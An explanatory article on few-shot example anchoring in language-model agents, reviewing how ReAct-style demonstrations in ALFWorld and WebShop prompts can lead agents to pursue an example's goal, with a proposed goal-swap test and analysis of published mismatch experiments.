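# Few-shot example anchoring: when language-model agents pursue the example's goal instead of the current task

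## How examples are used in an agent's prompt

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly prompting a large language model for the next action. This may be a web search, a button click or a move in a simulated kitchen. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result. Developers often add worked examples to the prompt to show what a good attempt looks like. For an agent, an example (or demonstration) is usually a whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of observations, thoughts and actions from one attempt at a task.

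Demonstrations usually help an agent, but they can also lead it to look for the object in the example, repeat the example's plan or work towards the example's goal, leaving the current task undone. Few-shot example anchoring is a name for this effect. The evidence for it is mostly indirect, because most studies record whether an agent succeeded, not what a failing agent was trying to do. The first reasons to suspect the examples are their position in the prompt and how much of it they fill.

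### Learning from the prompt

A language model normally learns during training, when an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied what a model can pick up after training, with no change to its weights. They put an instruction, some demonstrations or both into the prompt and let the model continue the text. For example, a prompt might contain several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then one English sentence alone. The most likely continuation is the French translation of that last sentence. They called this in-context learning, though "learning" may overstate it, since they left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training.

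The same paper classified prompts by their number of "shots", or demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt adds one, and a few-shot prompt has as many as fit in the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. GPT-3 could fit 10 to 100 demonstrations in its window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few. Most of the other tasks showed the same trend.

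Context windows have since grown from GPT-3's 2,048 tokens to GPT-4o's 128,000 (*Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, 2025), and the largest hold several million (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, 2025). Prompts can therefore include hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, a practice known as many-shot prompting. *AdapShot* (2026) traces the systematic study of this practice to work from 2024 that found substantial gains from hundreds of examples.

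In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), adding demonstrations raised performance at first, but as the prompt kept growing, performance fell below that of a prompt with none. In settings where demonstrations already did worse than plain step-by-step reasoning, replacing random demonstrations with retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The paper attributes these results to long inputs impairing reasoning and to demonstrations distracting the model from the problem it has to solve. The two effects are hard to separate because every added example also lengthens the prompt.

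Demonstrations are still useful. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that they improve results on web-agent tasks and on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles.

### The agent loop

Translating a sentence takes one call to the model, but an agent may need dozens, and the model carries nothing over between calls except what the software puts back into its input. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* and a report on it by InfoQ (2026) describe how a current coding agent handles this. The software sends the prompt to the model. If the output asks for a tool, the software runs the tool, collects the result, appends the model's reasoning and the tool call to the original prompt, and sends it all again. This cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished. The user's next message starts another cycle, with the earlier ones still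 in the prompt.

The total amount of text sent therefore grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Developers reduce the cost with prompt caching, which reuses computation on the unchanged part of the prompt, but the cached text stays in the context.

The model receives the demonstrations again before every action, so an example at the top of the prompt can influence the fortieth step as well as the first. The agent's own past steps accumulate in the same context window, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier results added to the prompt as extra learning examples.

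### The ReAct format

Much of the research on demonstrations in agents rests on a single prompt design from 2022. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, a title that joins "reasoning" and "acting", began with the usual description of an agent. At step t the agent has a context

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where each o is an observation from the environment and each a is an action, and it picks its next action according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ). Their change was to let the agent also "act" by writing a sentence. Such a thought does nothing to the environment. It simply joins the context, so that later steps can draw on it. In the household game described below, the environment answers a thought with "OK." and waits for the next move.

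In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues prompted a frozen model, Google's PaLM-540B, with trajectories that people had written by hand. These included thoughts where they were useful for breaking the goal into parts, noting that a part was complete, choosing the next part, or guessing where an object might be. The formula for cₜ omits these demonstrations, but in practice they come before cₜ in the prompt, and the policy depends on them too.

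### Three test environments

ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text game set in simulated homes. The agent gets a list of the furniture in a room and a one-line task, then types commands such as "go to fridge 1" or "open drawer 2". It cannot see inside closed containers, so much of the work is searching. If a command fails, the game replies "Nothing happens." The usual test set has 134 tasks, all in rooms absent from the training set. Researchers still use the game, as in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026).

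The tasks fall into six types. The sample tasks in the table below come from *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024), and the counts come from Shridhar and colleagues. The success rates come from the ReAct experiments and are averaged over six prompts per type.

| Type | Sample task | Test tasks | ReAct's average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put | Find some apple and put it in sidetable | 24 | 65% |
| Clean | Put a clean apple on table | 31 | 39% |
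| Heat | Put a hot pie on table | 23 | 83% |
| Cool | Put a cool tomato on table | 21 | 76% |
| Examine | Examine the mug with the desklamp | 18 | 55% |
| Put-two | Put two cellphone in sofa | 17 | 24% |

The wording of these tasks matters for anchoring because a clean task and a heat task can differ by one adjective. The agent has to go to the sink for the clean task and the microwave for the heat task, but the other steps (searching, picking up, carrying, putting down) look much the same.

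*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces a mock shopping site with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests averaging about 16 words. The agent searches, opens product pages, picks options such as size or colour, and buys one item. It succeeds fully only if the purchase meets every requirement in the request.

*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TextCraft, in which an agent must make an item from the game Minecraft by following crafting recipes. Some ingredients need crafting first, and the list of recipes includes up to ten irrelevant ones.

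In 2022, ReAct outperformed trained agents on ALFWorld and WebShop with only one or two examples in the prompt. For each ALFWorld task type, the researchers wrote three trajectories and put two of them in each prompt, which gives six ordered pairs. The success rate averaged 57% across the six trials and ranged from 48% to 71%. The same prompts without thoughts reached 45% at best. BUTLER, an agent that Shridhar's team had trained on 100,000 expert trajectories per task type, reached 37%. On WebShop, ReAct had a 40% success rate with a single example, compared with about 29% for trained agents and 59.6% for expert humans.

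Those scores are now out of date. When Rozanov and Rei ran ReAct's examples on newer open models, success on ALFWorld ranged from 10% with a small Qwen model to 89% with a larger one. The format of one or two full trajectories followed by the new task has lasted. Yao and colleagues had a practical reason to use so few examples, noting that complex tasks need more demonstrations than the input limit could easily hold.

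### One prompt from top to bottom

Rozanov and Rei, whose own agent writes its goal out again at every step, print a complete ALFWorld prompt for a heat task. Without the lines they added for their method, it runs in this order:

1. An instruction: "Interact with a household to solve a task. Here are 2 examples:"
2. The first example. It opens with a list of everything in a kitchen, from thirteen cabinets to a toaster, and the task of putting a hot apple in the fridge. The trajectory follows: the agent checks the fridge, finds an apple on the dining table, heats it in the microwave and puts it in the fridge.
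3. The second example, in another kitchen, where the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. It tries the fridge and three countertops before it finds one.
4. A line to introduce the real task: "Here is the task."
5. The current room and, after it, the current task, in exactly the form the examples used: "Your task is to:" and a short phrase.
6. The history of the current attempt, which is empty at first and grows with every action and reply.

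Only the sentence "Here is the task." separates the completed examples from the current task. The text before and after it has the same format, the same kinds of furniture and the same commands.

The goals of the example and the current task can be just as close. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) illustrate ReAct's layout with a prompt in which the example task is to put a spray bottle on the toilet and the current task is to put a soap bottle there.

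Rozanov and Rei measured ReAct's ALFWorld examples at 590 to 935 tokens each on average, depending on the task type, so a pair takes up roughly 1,200 to 1,900 tokens. A typical task line, "Your task is to: put a clean knife in countertop", is ten words long, or about 16 tokens at the same rate of tokens per word. The current goal is therefore about one per cent as long as the pair of examples.

As a run proceeds, its growing history makes the current goal an even smaller share of the prompt. Rozanov and Rei's runs on ALFWorld could last 50 steps, whereas the two printed heat examples contain eight and ten actions. If its steps were about as long as those in the examples, a full-length run would add perhaps two to four thousand tokens. This is a loose estimate, since some replies list everything on a countertop and others are two words long. The current goal is the last thing in the prompt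 at the first step, but by the fortieth it is somewhere in the middle, between the two solved examples and a long record of actions and replies.

ReAct's format reduces this problem slightly. In its demonstrations, the first thought after the task line states a plan, so an agent that imitates the format will restate its own goal near the start of its history. But both examples contain the same kind of restatement, and they come earlier in the prompt. The model still has to pick out one short line from several thousand tokens of very similar text, in which two other lines have the same form but different content. This doesn't prove that the agent will pursue an example's goal.

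### Why matched examples hide the problem

In ReAct's ALFWorld experiments, the two demonstrations always came from the same task type as the current task, so an agent with a cleaning task saw two cleaning trajectories. Verma and colleagues point out that the ReAct paper gives no reason for this. In their own tests, success fell steeply when the examples came from a different task type.

Matching the examples to the task type is a sensible way to get good results, but it makes it hard to tell what the agent is doing. Suppose an agent ignores the verb in its task and copies the examples' plan of finding an object, taking it to the sink, washing it and putting it down. With matched examples that plan is correct, so the agent passes as long as it gets the object and destination right. An agent that worked out the plan from its task line would produce the same trajectory and the same score. Only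 a copied object or destination would cause a failure, and the score would not distinguish it from any other failed run.

WebShop has a similar limitation. Every task is to find a product and buy it, so the example's plan always fits, though its product seldom does. In ReAct's only demonstration, the agent buys a citrus deodorant.

Matching also requires someone to sort the tasks by type beforehand. Prasad and colleagues objected to this and gave their agents one common prompt for all of ALFWorld, with short demonstrations of basic skills plus full trajectories for just two task types, heat and examine. Using GPT-3.5, ReAct solved 43.3% of the test tasks with this prompt and 56.7% with its original matched prompts. With only the basic-skill demonstrations, it solved 3.3% of the tasks in a separate development set, so the agent clearly relied heavily on seeing a whole task completed.

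The results by task type only partly support attributing the gap between 43.3% and 56.7% to mismatched examples. Cool tasks, which had no full trajectory of their own in the common prompt, rose from 33.3% to 80.9% with matched examples, while heat tasks, which had one in both prompts, barely changed. But examine tasks rose from 55.6% to 83.3% even though they also had their own trajectory in the common prompt, and clean tasks fell from 67.7% to 41.9% with matched examples. The two prompts also differ in more than task type, each figure comes from a single run on a few dozen tasks at most, and a success rate cannot show whether an agent that failed to cool a tomato had been trying to heat it.

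## What counts as pursuing the example's goal

Goal substitution occurs when an agent pursues an example's goal instead of its current task's goal. It is a narrow form of example anchoring, which covers any influence of a demonstration that makes the agent worse at its task. A run counts as goal substitution if the agent takes steps that the example's goal requires but the current goal does not, takes them instead of steps the current goal requires, and does so because an example showed that goal.

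"Goal" here means only the end state that a task line describes, such as a cold tomato on a table, whether or not the model represents it internally. It is harder to establish that an agent pursued the example's goal because of the example. A single run can show an agent heating a tomato that it should have cooled, but finding out whether it would have acted differently after other examples requires comparing prompts.

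### Heating an apple, cooling a tomato

Suppose both examples in an ALFWorld prompt show an agent heating an apple in the microwave and putting it on a table. The current task is "Put a cool tomato on table". According to Rozanov and Rei, the agent has to find the tomato, cool it with the fridge and put it on a table. The game's commands name the operation, the object and the appliance, so different errors produce different commands.

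| Kind of run | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Correct | Takes the tomato, enters "cool tomato 1 with fridge 1", puts it on the table |
| Copied format | Writes thoughts and commands in the style of the examples |
| Copied method | Searches the same places in the same order as the examples, then cools the tomato |
| Copied content | Takes an apple, enters "cool apple 1 with fridge 1", puts it on the table |
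| Goal forgetting | Puts the tomato on the table without cooling it, or wanders about holding it |
| Missing knowledge | Enters "cool tomato 1 with microwave 1" |
| Goal substitution | Takes the tomato to the microwave, enters "heat tomato 1 with microwave 1", puts it on the table |

Developers usually want an agent to copy the example's format, but doing so can still cause a failure. Older versions of ALFWorld used the command "put apple 1 in/on table 1". Rozanov and Rei note that a December 2024 release replaced it with a "move" command. An agent with an old example in its prompt might cool the tomato correctly and then fail at the last step because it uses "put". This would be example anchoring, but the agent would still be pursuing the current task's goal.

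A copied method can also do harm. *Align While Search* (2025) reports on an agent trained on household searches that then had to search homes with a similar layout but with the objects in different places. In 84.5% of these searches, the agent repeated a sequence of rooms from its training. It was still looking for the right object, but in the wrong places. The agent learned its routes in training rather than from examples in a prompt, so this result illustrates the type of error but doesn't show that prompt examples cause it.

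Copied content is hard to separate from a copied goal because the object is part of the goal. Suppose the example shows an agent heating an apple, and the current task is to cool a tomato. An agent that cools an apple has copied only the object, and one that heats the tomato has copied only the verb, so neither has fully adopted the example's goal. In ALFWorld, the simplest convention is to count a copied verb as pursuing the example's goal, since the verb fixes the task type and most of the plan, and to count a copied object or destination as copied content. This convention does not work for WebShop, where the product is the goal. An agent that buys the example's deodorant when the customer wanted a jacket is pursuing the example's goal, while one that borrows only the price limit is copying content. Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by recording the verb, object and destination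 separately.

Goal forgetting means losing track of the current goal. Rozanov and Rei designed their agent around the observation that agents stop following their original goal in longer interactions, but that observation doesn't cover what replaces the goal. Forgetting could lead to substitution if an agent that has lost track of "cool" falls back on the "heat" in its examples. Goal drift is broader than forgetting or substitution, since it covers any gradual departure from the goal over a long run.

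The definition also assumes a clear task. If the prompt ended with "Now do the tomato", heating it would be a sensible reading, because only the examples would indicate what to do, as in a translation prompt that contains only sentence pairs. "Put a cool tomato on table" states the goal without relying on the examples. "Get the tomato ready for dinner" states it only partly, and a study of goal substitution should leave such tasks out.

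*TRAIL* (2025), which classifies agent errors, attributes misunderstood tasks partly to ambiguous prompts, unclear instructions, and models' inability to tell instructions in the prompt from instructions in data. The last of these is closest to goal substitution, because an example's task line is background material that looks exactly like an instruction.

### Hard cases

An agent given the task "Put two cellphone in sofa" puts one phone on the sofa and stops. If each of its examples involved placing a single object, its behavior matches them, but it may instead have lost count or failed to find another phone. When Verma and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Instruct single-object "put" examples for put-two tasks, it succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 52% with matched examples. They reported only success rates, so their results don't show how many of the failed runs ended with one object in place.

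An agent that stops after placing one phone shows goal substitution only if single-object examples make this more common. Testing that requires a comparison with examples in which the agent places two objects. Heat, cool and clean examples would not work, because they also involve only one object.

Sometimes the example's task includes the current one. For instance, the example may show an agent heating an apple and putting it on a table, when the current task is only to put an apple on a table. The agent might heat the apple unnecessarily and then put it on the table, which counts as copying the example's method. If it never gets to the table because it keeps trying to heat the apple, it is pursuing the example's goal instead of its own.

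Verma and colleagues also tested heat examples on put tasks, and GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 18% to 0%. If the game checks only where the object ends up, simply replaying the examples' plan should not have caused this, because an agent that heated the right object and took it to the right place should have passed. Perhaps agents got stuck trying to heat things like soap bottles, or perhaps they also copied the object or destination from the examples. The test set has only 24 put tasks, so the drop amounts to about four runs.

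An agent might also write "I need to cool the tomato" and then heat it. This counts as goal substitution if the examples caused it, because the definition is based on what the agent does. An experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) supports scoring actions over answers. Mouseli and Moayedi had two small Qwen models move files whose locks changed in the background, so the agent had to work out from its history which files were locked. When they supplied reasoning written for a history with one lock value changed, the agent acted on that reasoning even when it conflicted with the agent's own history. The agent's answers about the locks, given without reasoning, were a limited guide to its actions.

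Asking an agent what its task is would therefore be a weak test of which goal it is pursuing. Its thoughts just before an action may be more informative, since the models tended to act on the reasoning in their context. But an agent's actions can also fail to match its thoughts. Verma and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Instruct followed a thought with an invalid action 40% of the time.

### A test that swaps the goal

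To detect goal substitution, a researcher can hold the current task fixed and swap the goal in the examples. One set of prompts contains examples that heat an apple, and another contains examples that clean an apple. The room, the destination and the length of the examples stay the same, and so does the task of cooling a tomato. The researcher counts how often the agent tries to heat the tomato with each set of prompts, and subtracts:

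pull of the heating examples = P(agent tries to heat | examples heat) − P(agent tries to heat | examples clean)

The subtraction removes heating that has nothing to do with the examples, which might happen because a model associates tomatoes with cooking. With the roles reversed, the same runs also measure the pull of the cleaning examples. The numbers below are invented and assume 100 runs for each kind of prompt.

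| Examples in the prompt | Tries to heat | Tries to clean | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat an apple | 30 | 4 | 45 |
| Clean an apple | 6 | 22 | 45 |
| Cool an apple | 5 | 3 | 75 |

The pull of the heating examples is 30 − 6 = 24 percentage points, and the pull of the cleaning examples is 22 − 4 = 18 points. The agent tried to heat the tomato in 30 runs, and in about 6 of them it would probably have done so even without the heating examples. The test doesn't identify which 6, so it measures the examples' average effect but not their effect on a single run.

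The success column alone would not show any of this. It shows that the agent's success rate fell by 30 points with mismatched examples, and the rate is the same for heating and cleaning examples even though the agent went wrong in different ways. Another agent could have the same success rates and a pull of zero if unfamiliar examples led it to keep opening cabinets until its steps ran out, without ever heating or cleaning anything.

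Agents fail on ALFWorld for several reasons. *ReflexGrad* (2025) examines the 33 test tasks its agent failed when running on Qwen-3-8B. In 21, the agent did not identify the right appliance, such as the microwave for heating. In 8, it did not reach the right place within 55 steps, and the other 4 failures came from errors in the agent's own progress score.

A prompt with no examples makes a poor baseline, because Prasad and colleagues' agents solved almost nothing without a full trajectory to follow. An agent that never finds the tomato has no opportunity to heat it, so the baseline would be low because agents failed too early to show whether they would heat it. Examples with some other goal avoid most of this problem.

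A step should also count only if it serves the example's goal and not the current task. If an example ends with a hot apple in the fridge, as one of Rozanov and Rei's does, a trip to the fridge fits both the example's goal and the task of cooling a tomato. The examples should therefore end with the apple on a table. A trip to the microwave is weak evidence by itself, since the agent may be looking for the tomato inside. Carrying the tomato there and entering the heat command is much better evidence, and the attempt should count even if the command fails.

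Some agents will heat the tomato, notice the mistake and cool it. These runs still count as pursuing the example's goal, even if they end in success. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful scoring model. Its annotators marked every failure in a run, including those the agent recovered from, and then identified the earliest one it did not recover from.

Small samples make the effect hard to measure in practice. With 100 independent runs per prompt, the 95% margin of error on the invented 24-point effect is about 10 points either way. With one run on each of ALFWorld's 21 cool tasks, the margin would be about 22 points, so the effect would be barely distinguishable from zero.

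Researchers could run more trials by starting each one just before the decision that matters. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, froze an agent's context just before a point where agents tend to go wrong, then asked the model for its next action. In the tomato task, a researcher could freeze a run once the agent is holding the tomato, swap the examples earlier in the prompt and ask for the next command. The frozen history should not include a thought that already states the plan, because the model may just follow it.

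Another possible check is to compare the environment before and after a run. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this for office software such as Slack and Google Calendar. A run fails if it leaves any change that the task does not account for, apart from details such as timestamps. In a kitchen, the same rule would fail a run that needlessly heated a tomato, even if the tomato ended up on the right table, but it would miss attempted actions that had no effect in the game.

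### The borrowed word

The term "anchoring" comes from the psychology of judgement. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the wheel's number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

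Like the wheel experiment, the goal-swapping test keeps the question fixed and changes the anchor. The comparison is otherwise loose, because the number on the wheel was irrelevant, whereas a developer chooses an example for the agent to follow, and following it is usually right. An estimate can also move partway towards an anchor, but there is no halfway point between heating a tomato and cooling it. An agent may combine the verb from the example with the object from its own task, but this is a mixture of two goals rather than a point on a scale.

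Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as people starting from the anchor and adjusting too little. The definition of goal substitution doesn't imply that an agent starts from the example's goal and adjusts it. Researchers have studied the circuits behind numerical anchoring in language models, but the outcome there is a shifted number rather than a substituted goal.

### Lists of agent errors

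There are now many lists of the ways agents fail. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) combines findings from 27 papers into one taxonomy. Several lists have a category for working on the wrong problem, where goal substitution would most naturally fit.

Pysklo and colleagues used 31 error types. One of them, "goal misalignment", includes solving a different problem from the one in the prompt and missing an implicit requirement, and their published results merge it into a larger group of reasoning failures. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) has a "goal understanding error", and *MemGen* (2025) has "demand misunderstanding". *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures from five environments, including ALFWorld and WebShop, into eight types. One type, "instruction misinterpretation", covers both misunderstood prompts and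 answers in the wrong format, so it cannot separate a substituted goal from a formatting mistake.

Other categories match the neighbouring errors. *BenchTrace* (2026) lists an error type for text adventure games that includes using the correct verb with the wrong object, such as cooling an apple instead of a tomato. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses "action mismatch" for actions that contradict the agent's reasoning.

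The AgentRx list of failure categories would split goal substitution in two. Barke and colleagues assigned each of 170 failed runs to one of nine categories, partly by asking whether the agent's plan was correct. An agent told to cool the tomato would fall under "intent–plan misalignment" if it planned to heat it, and under "instruction/plan adherence failure" if it planned to cool it but then heated it. Their percentages correspond to 13 runs in the first category and 41 in the second. Both categories cover many other errors, so the counts are weak evidence of how common goal substitution is.

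These categories mostly describe what went wrong in a run, not what in the prompt led to it. *AgentDebug*, for example, groups errors by the part of the agent involved, such as memory or planning. If the examples led the agent to heat the tomato, the run would be classified as a misunderstood instruction or a planning error, with no mention of the examples.

MIRAGE-Bench comes closest to recording why agents pursue the wrong goal. One of its three kinds of unfaithful action includes pursuing irrelevant goals, and Zhang and colleagues identified six settings that tend to trigger unfaithful actions. The settings include pop-ups, badly specified instructions and histories full of repeated mistakes, but not misleading demonstrations.

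## What happens when the examples show a different task

The most direct evidence on mismatched examples comes from Verma and colleagues' experiments with ReAct in ALFWorld. They kept ReAct's prompt layout, changed the examples in a dozen ways, and recorded how often agents succeeded. A year later, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) expanded the study to more models and added some results from WebShop.

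The models solved between 23% and 57% of their tasks when the examples matched, but none solved more than 7% when both examples showed the wrong type of task. Neither version measured which goal the failing agents pursued, and goal substitution is only one of several possible explanations for the drop.

### Matched, mixed and mismatched examples

Verma and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct on all 134 test tasks. To save money, they ran GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60 tasks, ten of each type. The 2025 version added GPT-4-0613, also on 60 tasks.

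The table gives success rates for four sets of examples. In the "one mismatched" prompts, the first example came from another task type and the second from the current one. The six-example prompts had one example of each task type, with the current task type last.

| Model | Both matched | One mismatched | Both mismatched | Six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6% | 28.3% | 1.6% | 32% |
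| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7% | 17.9% | 5.2% | Too long for the model |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 16.6% | 0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 26.7% | 20% | 3.3% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 60% | 6.6% | 50% |

The two versions of the study differ in some details. The later one gives GPT-3.5-Instruct's matched score as 50.7% and lists the first GPT-4 as an older release than the 2024 appendix does. Neither difference affects the main result.

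With two mismatched examples, Claude went from 34 solved tasks to 4 and GPT-3.5-Instruct went from 60 to 7, which is far too large a drop to be chance. The exact success rates after the drop are less certain. Bhambri and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals are about as wide as one would expect from 100 tasks per model, although each model was tested on either 134 or 60. Their interval for GPT-4's score of zero runs from zero to zero, but a model that solves none of 60 tasks could still have a true success rate of about 5%.

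With one mismatched example, only GPT-3.5-Instruct did clearly worse than with two matched examples, dropping from 60 solved tasks to 24. Each GPT-4 model lost four tasks out of 60, which could easily be chance, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude did slightly better. Both versions of the text say that performance "significantly reduces" in this condition, which is a much stronger claim than the table supports.

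Even that drop is hard to interpret, because swapping in a mismatched example also removes a matched one. Perhaps GPT-3.5-Instruct needed two matched examples and would have done just as badly with only one. The study has no run with a single matched example, so this possibility can't be ruled out. It also has no run without examples, so we can't tell whether mismatched examples were worse than none.

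The effect of mismatched examples on GPT-3.5-Turbo also depends on the format of the examples. In a separate test, the researchers moved all the thoughts in each example to the beginning, before the first action. GPT-3.5-Turbo then solved 46.6% of tasks when both examples matched, 28.3% when one did and 10.4% when neither did. One mismatched example therefore lowered its score by 18 points, though it caused no loss in the standard format. With six examples, the model solved 40.3%.

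The six-example results are hard to explain if example goals compete with the current goal simply by taking up space in the prompt. Five of the six examples showed a different goal, yet no model lost more than four tasks out of 60. Putting the matched example last probably helped. The researchers also tried putting it first and in the middle, and chose the last position because GPT-3.5-Turbo did best with it, but they give no scores for the other positions.

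### Commands the examples never showed

ALFWorld tasks share up to 80% of their actions, but the actions that differ include the one that determines whether the agent succeeds. Bhambri and colleagues had expected mismatched examples to do little harm because of the overlap.

The researchers chose the mismatched pairs arbitrarily and used the same pairing throughout. The last column below follows from what each task type requires.

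| Current task | Examples shown | Needed command missing from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Put | Examine | Put the object down |
| Clean | Cool | Clean the object |
| Heat | Put | Heat the object |
| Cool | Put-two | Cool the object |
| Examine | Clean | Switch on the lamp |
| Put-two | Heat | None |

The standard prompt contains no list of commands, so an agent learns the game's vocabulary from the examples. An agent that has to heat an egg after seeing two "put" examples may have the right goal but not the command it needs, "heat egg 1 with microwave 1". It might put the egg in the microwave and look for a start button. For five of the six task types, the prompt left out a command the agent needed, so even an agent that pursued the right goal throughout would be expected to score low.

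This explanation also fits the other columns of the results. When the prompt includes one matched example, the models can copy the missing command from it, and most recover completely or almost completely. One example of the right goal could also make goal substitution rarer, but it is harder to see why goal substitution would vanish for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude while the prompt still contained a mismatched example.

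Besides knowing how to word commands, an agent may need to see how the steps of a whole task fit together, and missing know-how covers both. When Prasad and colleagues gave their agents short demonstrations of basic skills but no complete task, the agents solved almost nothing.

Two smaller tests avoid the problem of missing commands because their examples contained every command the agent needed. A put-two task only requires doing the "put" task twice, and a put task only requires doing the "heat" task without the heating. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success still fell from 52% to 9% on put-two tasks with "put" examples, and from 18% to 0% on put tasks with "heat" examples.

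These two results are therefore better evidence of anchoring than the much larger main experiment. But the drops are very small, about seven tasks in one and four in the other, and the researchers don't report how the failed runs ended.

The 2025 version prints an agent's thoughts from one run with two mismatched examples. The task was to put a pencil on a shelf, but going by the pairing above, the examples showed an agent examining objects under a lamp. The agent stated the current goal correctly in its first thought. It found a pencil on a desk, looked at several shelves, and concluded that there was nowhere to put the pencil. Towards the end it said there were "no household members available to assist me".

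None of the printed thoughts mentions a lamp. The agent seems to have known its task but been unable to find the command for it, though this is a guess because the thoughts appear without the actions. The agent also failed this task with two matched examples, rejecting one shelf because it was empty and another because it had a mug on it. One transcript can't show what usually happened, but it shows that an agent can fail with mismatched examples while still pursuing its own goal.

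### Changes that kept the task type

The other variations kept the examples' task type but changed their wording, their thoughts or the route the agent took. They help in judging the main result because one of them, using synonyms, lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score as much as changing the task type did.

| Change to the matched examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | GPT-4-0613 | Claude 3 Opus |
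|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| Thoughts removed | 34.3% | 44% | Not run | 70% | 43.3% |
| Thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 40% | 50% |
| Thoughts moved and anonymised | 41% | 50.7% | 33.3% | 26.6% | 46.6% |
| Order within thoughts reversed | 28.3% | 42.5% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Thoughts replaced by a placebo | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 30% |
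| Failed commands added | 43.3% | 47% | 50% | 60% | 53.3% |
| Failed commands explained | 41.6% | 44.7% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 10% | 50% |
| New destination, pointless steps added | 30% | 42.5% | 23.3% | 20% | 46.6% |
| Shortest possible route | 20.1% | 39.5% | 50% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

The placebo was an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. The GPT models did about as well with it as with real thoughts, or better, which is a large part of the researchers' case that ReAct's thoughts contribute little. Claude's success rate, however, fell from 56.6% to 30% with the placebo.

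GPT-4-0613 solved 70% of tasks without thoughts and 26.7% with them. The researchers ran all their mismatch tests with thoughts in the examples, a format this model already handled badly. Tests without thoughts would have left much more room for a wrong example to lower the score.

The anonymised version replaced names in the thoughts with phrases such as "the object" and "the desired location". Every model scored lower with it, by between 3 and 13 points, than in the row above, where the thoughts are also at the start but still contain names. Removing the names should have raised scores if agents were failing because they picked up object names from the examples' thoughts.

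That is only limited evidence against copied names. The examples' actions and the game's replies still named every object, so an agent could copy "apple" from a command instead of a thought. The examples also matched the task type, and copying might be more common when they don't.

A better reason to doubt that copied names explain the main result is that even matched examples usually involve a different object or destination from the current task. An agent that tended to copy names would fail with matched examples too, so copying can't explain the gap between matched and mismatched prompts unless a mismatch makes the copying worse. The variation with new destinations barely changed most scores, which is also evidence against this explanation. However, in the one such example that the researchers print, the apple still goes to the same sidetable as in the original.

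#### The synonym test

For the synonym test, the researchers replaced 36 words in the examples, changing "cabinet" to "cupboard" and "microwave" to "oven", for instance. The current task and the game kept the original words. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 27.6% to 1.6%, the same score it got with two mismatched examples, and both GPT-4 models also scored lower. GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude handled the change fairly well.

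A simple explanation is that GPT-3.5-Turbo copied the new words and the game rejected them. For example, the command "go to cupboard 1" fails in a room with only cabinets. A more serious problem in the printed prompt is that the automatic replacement also changed letters inside other words, apparently turning "pen" into "ballpointpen" wherever it occurred. The example agent therefore enters "oballpointpen refrigerator 1" instead of "open refrigerator 1", and the fridge contains a "saucepanato" instead of a potato.

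An agent that copied this example exactly could never open a container, so the test can't separate sensitivity to synonyms from sensitivity to a broken command. It still shows that GPT-3.5-Turbo's success can fall to the same level even when the examples show the right kind of goal.

### Rejected commands

GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate also fell sharply for a reason unrelated to the content of the examples. The Claude models had scored zero with ReAct's original prompt because they added explanations to their commands, so the researchers added an instruction to provide one action at a time and be concise. With the same instruction, GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate dropped to an average of 1% over six runs of the 134 tasks.

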